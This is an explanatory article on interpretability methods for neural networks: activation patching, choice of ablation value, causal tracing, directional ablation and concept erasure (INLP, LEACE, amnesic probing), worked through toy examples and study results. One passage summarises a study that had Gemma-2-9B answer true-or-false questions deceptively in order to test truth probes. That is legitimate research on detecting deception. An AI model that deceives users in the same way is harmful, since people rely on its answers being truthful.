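# Distorting a neural network's internal representations to find the features it relies on

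## What does it mean to distort an internal representation, and what can it show?

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an answer through a long series of intermediate calculations. Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern those calculations, but nobody chooses or labels what the intermediate results represent. To find out, a researcher can run the network on an ordinary input, change some of the intermediate numbers partway through, let the rest of the calculation proceed, and compare the answer with the one the network gives without the change. Such a change is called a distortion, and it leaves the input and the weights as they were. If the answer changes, it depended on the numbers that were distorted. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal calculations.

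### Activations, components and features

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer computes for one input are its activations, and the unit that computes each number is a neuron. A list of activations, treated as a vector, is an internal state of the network. A layer's representation is the way its activations encode information about the input.

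Much current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

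h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector for the raw input, and Attn_k and MLP_k are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add to it. Because these terms are summed, a researcher can subtract or swap what one component added and leave the other terms in place.

A network's structural components, such as heads, neurons and whole layers, may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. A single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are properties that the network encodes internally, and often model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. In this model, a state h is roughly a weighted sum of directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where φᵢ is the direction for one property and αᵢ is how strongly that property is present. Barez and colleagues report good support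 for the view that some properties are encoded this way, but also counterexamples that need a subspace or a curved shape instead of a line. They use the word "feature" only for structures that also influence behaviour, while the looser use covers anything the network encodes, whether or not it affects the answer.

### Measuring the effect

Suppose a researcher cuts the network in two at some layer. The early part, f, computes a state from the input, h = f(x). The late part, g, computes the answer from that state, g(h). A distortion replaces h by some other state h′, and the late part then runs as usual and gives g(h′). If M is a number calculated from the output, the effect of the distortion on this input is

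effect = M(g(h)) − M(g(h′))

and researchers usually average it over many inputs. When the target is a single component, h′ agrees with h everywhere else at the cut, and everything downstream of the cut follows from the altered state.

The choice of M takes some care. A language model's raw output is a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists the usual measures. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they are:

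- the probability of "Paris";
- the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer such as "Rome";
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t, where P is the model's normal set of probabilities and Q the set after the distortion. It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

These measures can rank the same distortions differently. Adding 2 to one logit multiplies that token's odds by about 7.4, which lifts a probability of 27% to 73% but a probability of 99% only to 99.9%. Measured by probability, a component that always adds 2 will therefore look decisive on one prompt and trivial on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most because it changes by 2 in both cases. But if a model strongly favours the wrong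 answer, a distortion that merely disrupts the calculation will bring the two answers' logits closer together, and the resulting rise in the logit difference can be mistaken for a recovery of the right answer. KL divergence registers every change in the output, including changes irrelevant to the question being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, which takes little computation compared with running the model.

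Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that the choice of metric can change a finding. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name. Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name in the prompt, then restored the heads' normal activations one at a time. This experiment identified both heads when they measured the effect by logit difference, but only one when they used probability.

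### Information that is present but unused

Take a state with three entries, h = (a, b, c) = (2, 3, 1), and a late part that computes

score = 2a + 0b − c = 4 + 0 − 1 = 3

Setting a to 0 reduces the score from 3 to −1, so a was raising the score. Setting c to 0 increases it from 3 to 4, so c was lowering it. Setting b to 0 leaves it at 3. Suppose b equals 3 whenever the input picture contains a dog and 0 whenever it does not. You could then use b to identify the dog pictures perfectly, even though b has no effect on the score.

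Researchers look for information in a state mainly with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations. An accurate probe shows that the property is decodable, but not that the late part of the network uses it. Barez and colleagues explain that the information may be left over from earlier processing, that the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property, and that a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks can encode linguistic properties of sentences even when their main task doesn't require them.

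Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the output, all within one network. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches much as a language model processes tokens, to count black squares and rectangles, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then ran it on pairs of images, one with two objects and one with the second object removed, and copied the activation at the remaining object's patch from the two-object run into the one-object run. Although that object is in both images, copying its activation in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes on object patches there recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, such probes were right more than 90% of the time, but copying the activation had no effect on the answer.

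Part of the late-layer result follows from the architecture. The network computes its answer from the CLS token, a separate summary position, so changing an object patch after the last attention step cannot affect the answer. The patch is then in the same position as b. The result for the CLS token itself is less obvious. Probes could decode the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, yet swapping it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing new information into the token in between. They tested one network on 20 pairs of artificial images, so their results show that the mismatch occurs but give little evidence of how common it is.

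Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with about nine billion parameters, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that decodes truth from its activations. They took candidate features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked these features once by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sharply the model's True/False logit difference responded to a small change in each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

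They then ablated features, distorting the state to remove the information those features carried. Removing features that were high in both rankings flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still produced a valid "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips were not caused by garbled output.

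The gap is real but smaller than the headline figure. When the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the rates were 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The comparison also favored the shared features, because they were chosen partly for the output's sensitivity to them. It is safer to conclude that a feature's alignment with the probe was a poor guide to its influence on the answer.

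Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what people or animals lose when a lesion destroys it, and early studies of artificial networks did the same by deleting units. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that units which respond selectively to one class of image, and so look easiest to interpret, are not necessarily more important to the task than unselective ones. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained three copies of a small image classifier on different sets of pictures and switched units off by zeroing their incoming weights and biases, which has the same result as holding their activations at zero. Removing a small share of a layer's units had little effect, so they removed half a layer at a time. In the copy trained on Japanese characters, damage to the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage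 points on one class and 0.4 on another. Meyes and colleagues concluded that no one measure is enough to establish a unit's importance, whether it is the strength of the unit's activity, its selectivity or the loss from deleting it. The caution about deletion applies to distortions too, but unlike a lesion, a distortion lasts for a single run, so the researcher can repeat that run with and without it.

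### Breaking a normal run and repairing a damaged one

Deleting part of a representation during a normal run tests whether that part is necessary for the behaviour. A researcher can also start from a run in which the behaviour has already failed and restore one activation, which tests whether that activation alone is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

Both tests commonly use activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one the network computed on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which should lead to "Paris". The researcher runs the network on both and saves the activations. Copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run is called noising. If the output is no longer "Rome", the original activation was necessary. Copying an activation from the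 Colosseum run into the Louvre run is called denoising. If the output becomes "Rome", the copied activation was sufficient. Because the prompts have the same language and grammar and call for the same kind of answer, either test detects only what differs between them. "Sufficient" therefore means sufficient given what the Louvre run already shares with the Colosseum run.

Researchers often report denoising results as the fraction of the lost logit difference that is recovered, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. This fraction can fall outside that range, as the three-number example shows. Suppose the damaged state is (0, 0, 0), which scores 0. Restoring only a raises the score to 4, above the normal score of 3, because c is still 0 and so doesn't lower it. The fraction recovered is 4/3.

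In that example, a has the same size of effect in both directions. Removing it from the normal run loses 4 points, and restoring it to the damaged run gains 4. The two effects always match when the late part is a plain weighted sum. They differ when it combines activations in some other way, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. Suppose the answer depends on two activations, A and B.

| How the answer depends on A and B | Damage A in a normal run | Restore A in a damaged run |
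|---|---|---|
| It needs both (AND) | The answer is lost | The answer stays lost, because B is still damaged |
| Either will do (OR) | The answer survives, because B is intact | The answer returns |

Noising alone would miss A in the OR case, and denoising alone would miss it in the AND case. Both arrangements occur in ordinary networks. An attention head and an earlier head it depends on behave like an AND gate, while two heads that do the same job behave like an OR gate.

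The results of noising and denoising also depend on the order of components in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. If the researcher restores one thing at a time, denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved activation already contains the result of every earlier step. A successful restoration therefore shows that the relevant information passes through that point, but it may not identify the earlier components that contributed to it.

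A circuit is a set of connected components proposed as the explanation of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues write that circuits in real models are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that a circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

### The choices behind every experiment

The experimenter has to decide where to distort, what to replace the original activation with, and how to measure the effect. The location can be as coarse as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, or as fine as one attention head, one neuron or one feature from an SAE. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse locations and narrowing down.

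The measured effect of a distortion depends on the replacement value, which is easy to overlook because zero looks like a neutral choice. In the three-number example, setting a to 0 lowers the score from 3 to −1, while setting it to 1 lowers the score only to 1. The measured effect of a is therefore 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, even though the network, input and output measure are the same. If a is never near 0 on ordinary inputs, the effect of 4 comes from a state that the network would not otherwise enter.

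## What should replace the original activation?

Suppose the state at the cut is a single number, h, which equals 0 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half, and the late part of the network simply outputs h. A researcher who replaces h with the same constant a on every input removes all the information it carries. The mean squared error against the normal output is then

E[(h − a)²] = Var(h) + (E[h] − a)²

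where E is the average over inputs. The variance, Var(h), is 1 here. It is the cost of the lost information, and every constant incurs it. The other term is the cost of choosing a constant away from the mean. With a = 0 the error is 1 + 1 = 2, and with a = 1, the mean of h, it is 1 + 0 = 1. Half of the error under zero ablation therefore comes from a wrong offset and not from lost information.

The table gives the usual replacements and the error each produces in this example. X is an input drawn at random from the dataset, and π(x) is an input the researcher has matched to x.

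| Replacement | New value h′ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | E[h(X)] | 1 |
| Added noise | h(x) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²) | σ² |
| Resample | h(X) | 2 |
| Matched counterfactual | h(π(x)) | 4, if π(x) always has the other value |
| Optimal constant | the a with the lowest expected loss | 1 |

### What each replacement tests

Setting a component's output to zero removes its term from the residual stream, which tests how the network performs without it. This is a sensible test for a feature that is absent from most inputs, because its usual value is zero. But a component may also add roughly the same vector for every input, and training will have adjusted the later layers to work with that vector. Zeroing the output removes that vector along with the information the component carries about the input.

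Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only the variation between inputs. Which variation it removes depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. A mean over sentences in which one person gives another a present still contains what those sentences have in common, so the ablation tests only what distinguishes one such sentence from another. A mean over general text removes more, but it can reintroduce the offset. If h averaged 3 in some other dataset, using that mean in the example would give an error of 1 + (1 − 3)² = 5.

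Adding noise tests how much the answer depends on the exact value of an activation. The noise is usually Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), and the researcher sets its spread, σ. In the example, σ = 1 gives the same error as mean ablation and σ = 3 gives an error of 9, so the researcher can get almost any effect by choosing σ. Noise also leaves some information behind; with σ = 0.1, you could still tell from the noisy value whether h had been 0 or 2. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call adding noise a partial ablation because the replacement still depends on the input, unlike in a total ablation such as zero or mean ablation.

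Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on another input chosen at random. It is also a total ablation, and tests whether the answer stays the same when the component carries information about an unrelated input. In the example, the new value is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so the average squared error is 2. That is double the error under mean ablation, although both methods remove the same information. Resampling inserts only values that the component really produces, but they may contradict the rest of the network's state.

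A matched counterfactual, like the one used with the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, reduces such contradictions and tests only for what differs between the two inputs. Researchers build these pairs in two ways, which can give very different effect sizes. In the first, the counterfactual calls for a different answer, so the inserted value pushes the late part toward the wrong answer, as in the table, where the error is 4. In the second, the counterfactual is neutral. For prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", where the model should continue with a later year, Li and Janson follow earlier work in changing the first year to one ending in 01, so that every continuation is equally valid.

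Their objections to counterfactuals are mostly practical. Someone has to devise pairs of texts by hand for each task, the two texts in a pair must match almost token for token, and many behaviours may have no suitable pair. The inserted value also depends on the original input, so it may still contain useful information about that input.

### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson ask what is the best the model could have done on a task without this component. They measure the loss gap, which is the average loss between the ablated model's predictions and the normal model's. A replacement can widen this gap by deleting information about the input or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may make the late part of the network respond as it would to some other input, or give it a combination of activations that never occurred in training. A measure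 of importance should reflect only the effect of deleting information.

Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant

a* = argmin_a E[L(g(a, X), g(h(X), X))]

where L is the loss and g(a, X) is the model's output on input X with the activation set to a. The proof that no total ablation gives a smaller loss gap is short. Write G(a) for the expected loss with constant a. If a method draws its replacement A at random, independently of the input, its expected loss is the average of G(A) over the draws. An average cannot be lower than the minimum, which is G(a*). Zero, mean and resample ablation all fall under this result. In practice Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the same step-by-step procedure that trains networks.

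In the example, the optimal constant is the mean because the late part outputs h unchanged. The two can differ when the late part is nonlinear. If it outputs h², the normal outputs are 0 and 4. Mean ablation gives an output of 1 and an average squared error of (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The best constant is √2, which gives an output of 2 and an average squared error of 4.

Li and Janson tested how much this matters in a real network, using GPT-2 small and the two-name sentences described earlier, a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). They ablated each attention head and MLP block in turn. For the median component, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 11% of the gap under zero ablation, 18% of the gap under resampling and 33% of the gap under mean ablation. The proof already guarantees that optimal ablation gives the smallest gap, but these results show that, on this task, most of what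 the older methods measured was something other than lost information.

The order of the components also changed. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from neutral counterfactuals, in which random names replaced the original ones. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. A researcher using zero ablation to pick the most important heads would get a noticeably different list.

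The choice of ablation affected whether handmade circuits looked poor. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which components GPT-2 small uses for IOI and for the year task. One way to check such a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and compare the resulting loss gap with that of circuits found by automated search. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the handmade circuits looked poor because the search found smaller circuits with loss gaps 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on the year task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had loss gaps only 29% lower on IOI and 42% lower on the year task.

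Li and Janson take this as a point in favour of their method, since careful manual study had presumably found the components that matter. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes the handmade circuits were right. Optimal ablation could also make small circuits look better than they are. Its constants contain nothing about the individual input, but gradient descent fits them to the task, so they can supply general information about the task that the circuit would otherwise have to provide. A mean over the task's prompts does this too, to a lesser degree.

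### Causal tracing and the trouble with noise

Noise became a standard replacement through causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a language model recalls facts. As Zhang and Nanda describe it, the researcher takes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower". Embeddings are the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the residual stream. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and it lowers the probability of "Paris". The researcher then applies denoising, often across several adjacent layers at once, and measures how much of that probability returns. Meng and colleagues found the largest recoveries in the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and proposed that the model retrieves the fact there.

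Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They compared corrupting the subject with noise to replacing it with a similar subject of the same length, such as "The Colosseum". When they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was barely visible with replacement. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak. The discrepancy appeared whether they measured probability or logit difference. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, token replacement instead produced the more concentrated effect.

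They also compared noise and replacement head by head on IOI, corrupting the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With every output measure they tried, the two methods detected different sets of heads. When they measured probability, for example, replacement detected three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and noise detected two. Noise detected one of the two heads that register the repetition, and replacement detected neither. All of these heads belong to the known circuit, so neither method produced false alarms on this task, but both missed much of the circuit.

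What they missed depended partly on which words the researchers corrupted. The circuit includes three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the end of the sentence. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name left most of these heads undetected. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the first mention and the other name, almost every combination of method and measure detected all three.

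Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise both removes information and pushes the model into states unlike any it produced in training, so that its usual mechanisms stop working. They offer three observations, which they call tentative.

- One head in the first layer normally helps by attending from the second mention of a name to the first. Under noise this attention pattern largely disappeared, and by two of the three measures the head appeared to harm performance.
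- On normal prompts the name movers give an average of 58% of their attention to the right name. After replacement the pattern was the same with the names exchanged. After noise it was split, with 26% on the right name and 21% on the other.
- The name movers take their direction largely from the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Restoring those heads after replacement recovered the whole of the lost logit difference. After noise it recovered about half.

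The split attention is weak evidence on its own, because a model whose mechanisms were all intact might well divide its attention between the two names if it had lost the information about which was repeated. The failed restoration is harder to explain this way, since it put back the signal that normally directs the name movers. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where possible, and noise only when no similar tokens exist or the two prompts cannot be aligned.

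Li and Janson tried a different remedy in GPT-2 XL. They kept causal tracing but replaced the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% on normal prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. This is consistent with noise leaving part of the subject's identity in place. They then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token of the prompt. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

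The peak is higher partly because they fitted the constant to leave as little probability missing as possible after each restoration. But that fitting would tend to raise the figures for the middle layers too, and those fell. A researcher using noise might have credited the middle attention layers with a modest role in recalling the fact, but with the constant they appear to have almost none.

### Conclusions that survive a change of ablation

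Two studies from 2026 repeated their main experiments with other kinds of ablation, and the central claim held in both. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Some circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and others of individual neurons. Their specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average accuracy lost when another task's circuit is ablated.

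Li and Subramani used zero ablation in their main experiments, then repeated them with mean ablation, averaging over altered versions of the task's prompts separately for each token position. They also used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to score which units belong in a circuit.

| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Gap under zero ablation (points) | Gap under mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
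| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With both zero and mean ablation, Li and Subramani found that the circuits of heads and MLP blocks were barely specific to their tasks, while the neuron circuits were much more so. The individual accuracy losses under the two ablations also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. The largest disagreements were in the neuron circuits that RelP found in two Llama models. For these, they measured how much more accuracy fell when they removed the circuit than when they removed a random set of the same size, as a share of normal accuracy. This figure dropped from 0.48 with zero ablation to 0.39 with mean ablation in one model, and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

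This seems to conflict with Li and Janson's finding that zero and mean ablation mostly measure spoofing. The results probably differ because the specificity gap subtracts the effect of one ablation from that of another of the same kind. If zeroing adds damage through a wrong offset, it adds some in both ablations, so much of it cancels. The damage doesn't cancel when researchers rank single components or judge one circuit by its total loss.

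Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, also rely on a contrast. They collected 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they found the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most, ablated them, and tested the model on the other tasks. If the model is modular, accuracy should fall more on tasks in the same domain than on others. Their main experiments used counterfactuals that call for a different answer, such as "The key on the table" for "The keys on the table". They avoided zeroing in these experiments because it can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to what the neurons do. As a check, they ran all three kinds of ablation on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each cell below gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks in the same domain and then on tasks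 in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The fall is larger within the domain in all twelve cells, but the result of one statistical test depended on the ablation. Han and colleagues compared how much performance on social tasks falls when the ablated neurons matter for other social tasks with how much it falls when they matter for other domains. The difference was statistically significant under mean and zero ablation but narrowly missed significance under counterfactual ablation (p = 0.066).

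The size of the effect depends heavily on the replacement value. Ablating physical-reasoning neurons caused a drop of 14.9 points with counterfactuals, about eight times the 1.8-point drop with the mean. Even the order of the domains changes: formal reasoning drops most under counterfactual and mean ablation, and language drops most under zero ablation. Han and colleagues expected the counterfactual figures to be the largest, because those values push the model towards a wrong answer, as in the example where the error was 4 instead of 1. They also chose the neurons by estimating the effect of this same counterfactual replacement, so the list favours neurons on which it has a large effect. The figures support the claim that these neurons matter more within their own domain than outside it, but they don't give a single measure of how much of the model's physical reasoning depends on them.

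## How can a distortion be aimed at one feature?

Neurons and attention heads are convenient targets because the architecture already separates them. But a network can spread one feature over many neurons and use each neuron for several features. Take a layer with two neurons and two features. Feature A points along r = (0.6, 0.8) and feature B along q = (0.8, −0.6). Both vectors have length 1 and they are at right angles. On some input A has strength 2 and B has strength 1, so the state is

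x = 2r + 1q = (2, 1)

A dot product gives each strength back: x·r = 2 and x·q = 1. The table compares three ways of trying to remove A.

| Distortion | New state | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Set neuron 2 to zero | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Remove the direction r | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |

Zeroing either neuron leaves some of A and changes B. Only the last distortion does what the researcher wanted.

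A feature can also be spread across several attention heads. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters on the current line of text. Five heads in the first layer together explained 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explained 97%. The output of each first-layer head lay roughly along a single line, and only the sum of these outputs traced the curve that encodes the count. Ablating one of these heads would damage the model's representation of the count without removing it.

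### Removing a direction

The last row of the table is an example of directional ablation. For a direction r of length 1, the new state is

x′ = x − (x·r)r

For a feature that needs several directions, the researcher puts perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the columns of a matrix U and computes x′ = x − UUᵀx. Either formula sets the feature's strength to zero, so it has the same wrong-offset problem as zero ablation if the strength is never near zero on ordinary inputs. The formula x′ = x − ((x − μ)·r)r, where μ is the average state, sets the strength to its mean instead.

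The example was easy because A and B were perpendicular. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and their directions must then overlap. Suppose B points along s = (1, 0) instead of q. The state is now 2r + s = (2.2, 1.6), and its dot product with r is 2.6, because part of B also lies along r. Removing r leaves (0.64, −0.48). This eliminates A, but it also shrinks B's contribution from length 1 to 0.8 and changes its direction. Any drop in performance could therefore come from losing A or from distorting B.

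The researcher also has to find r. Common choices are the weights of a linear probe, or the difference between the average state on inputs with the property and the average state on inputs without it. Even a good choice may not capture the whole property, since a second probe can often recover it from what is left after removing r.

### Erasing everything a linear classifier can use

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, deals with this by repetition. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the directions it uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. These steps repeat until a classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class. Each round can remove as many directions as there are classes, so the number removed grows quickly.

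Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found an exact condition that makes the repetition unnecessary. A linear classifier can do no better than a fixed guess if and only if every class has the same average state. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss at that class's average state. When the averages are all equal, the classifier therefore can't do better than if every input produced the same state, in which case the best it could do is a fixed guess.

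Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the states least, measured by mean squared distance:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here W rescales the space so that the state varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For example, let z be the concept, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let n be an unrelated quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the state is (z + n, n). The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so setting the first entry to 0 makes them equal and leaves (0, n). LEACE gives (n, n). It can remove z from the first entry and keep n there because the second entry is n. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting the first entry to 0.

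The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, while the late part of a network is nonlinear. If a state is 2 or −2 equally often when a property is present and 0 when it is absent, both averages are 0 and LEACE changes nothing, but a late part that computes the absolute value can still detect the property. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can block nonlinear recovery without destroying other information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that the guarantee holds for the dataset as a whole but not within each class of the task. The average states for men and women could match over all professions and still differ among nurses.

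### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on. BERT is a model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. They used INLP to remove one property at a time from BERT's final states and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%. All figures in the table are percentages.

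| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (most common class) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (grammatical role) | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
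| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries well, but removing them didn't reduce BERT's performance. Dependency labels were the hardest property to decode in absolute terms, and removing them reduced performance the most. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance (p = 0.87). With only six properties, the test could detect only a very strong correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a property can be easy to decode but unused at that stage of the network. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

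The dependency result is much less secure. INLP removed 738 directions from states with only 768 entries. BERT's accuracy at predicting a hidden word, as it does in training, fell to 4.7%, and removing 738 random directions lowered it to the same level. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct labels and retrained the output layer. This restored accuracy for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74%, so INLP had evidently removed other information too.

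Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with two methods that remove fewer directions, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per class, pointing from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. Both methods removed 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties, while INLP used 779, 765 and 240 projections. Each cell gives two word accuracies, the first after removing the property and the second after removing random directions.

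| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so there is no evidence that the property itself mattered in those two. With the other methods, all three properties pass the test. These results still support the claim that BERT uses dependency labels, but the estimated damage from losing them falls from about 85 points to 15 or 7. Much of INLP's extra removal seems to be indiscriminate. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), who proposed mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed gender information from word vectors and found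 that replacing INLP's later rounds with random projections gave similar results.

The erasure method also affects where a property appears to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. The LEACE result is easier to attribute to part of speech because LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

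Because LEACE changes so little, Belrose and colleagues could also erase part of speech from every layer of a model, which INLP can't do without reducing the output to gibberish. They worked from the first layer to the last, fitting each erasure to states that the earlier erasures had changed. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older method, SAL, also equalises the class averages but preserves less of the rest of the representation, and it raised the error to 3.24. A researcher using only SAL would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

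Even LEACE's figures may be too high. In three of the four Pythia models tested, erasure raised the error above that of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing part of speech alone shouldn't make a model worse than one that uses no context, so the erasures probably also disrupted other calculations.

### Switching off latents in a sparse autoencoder

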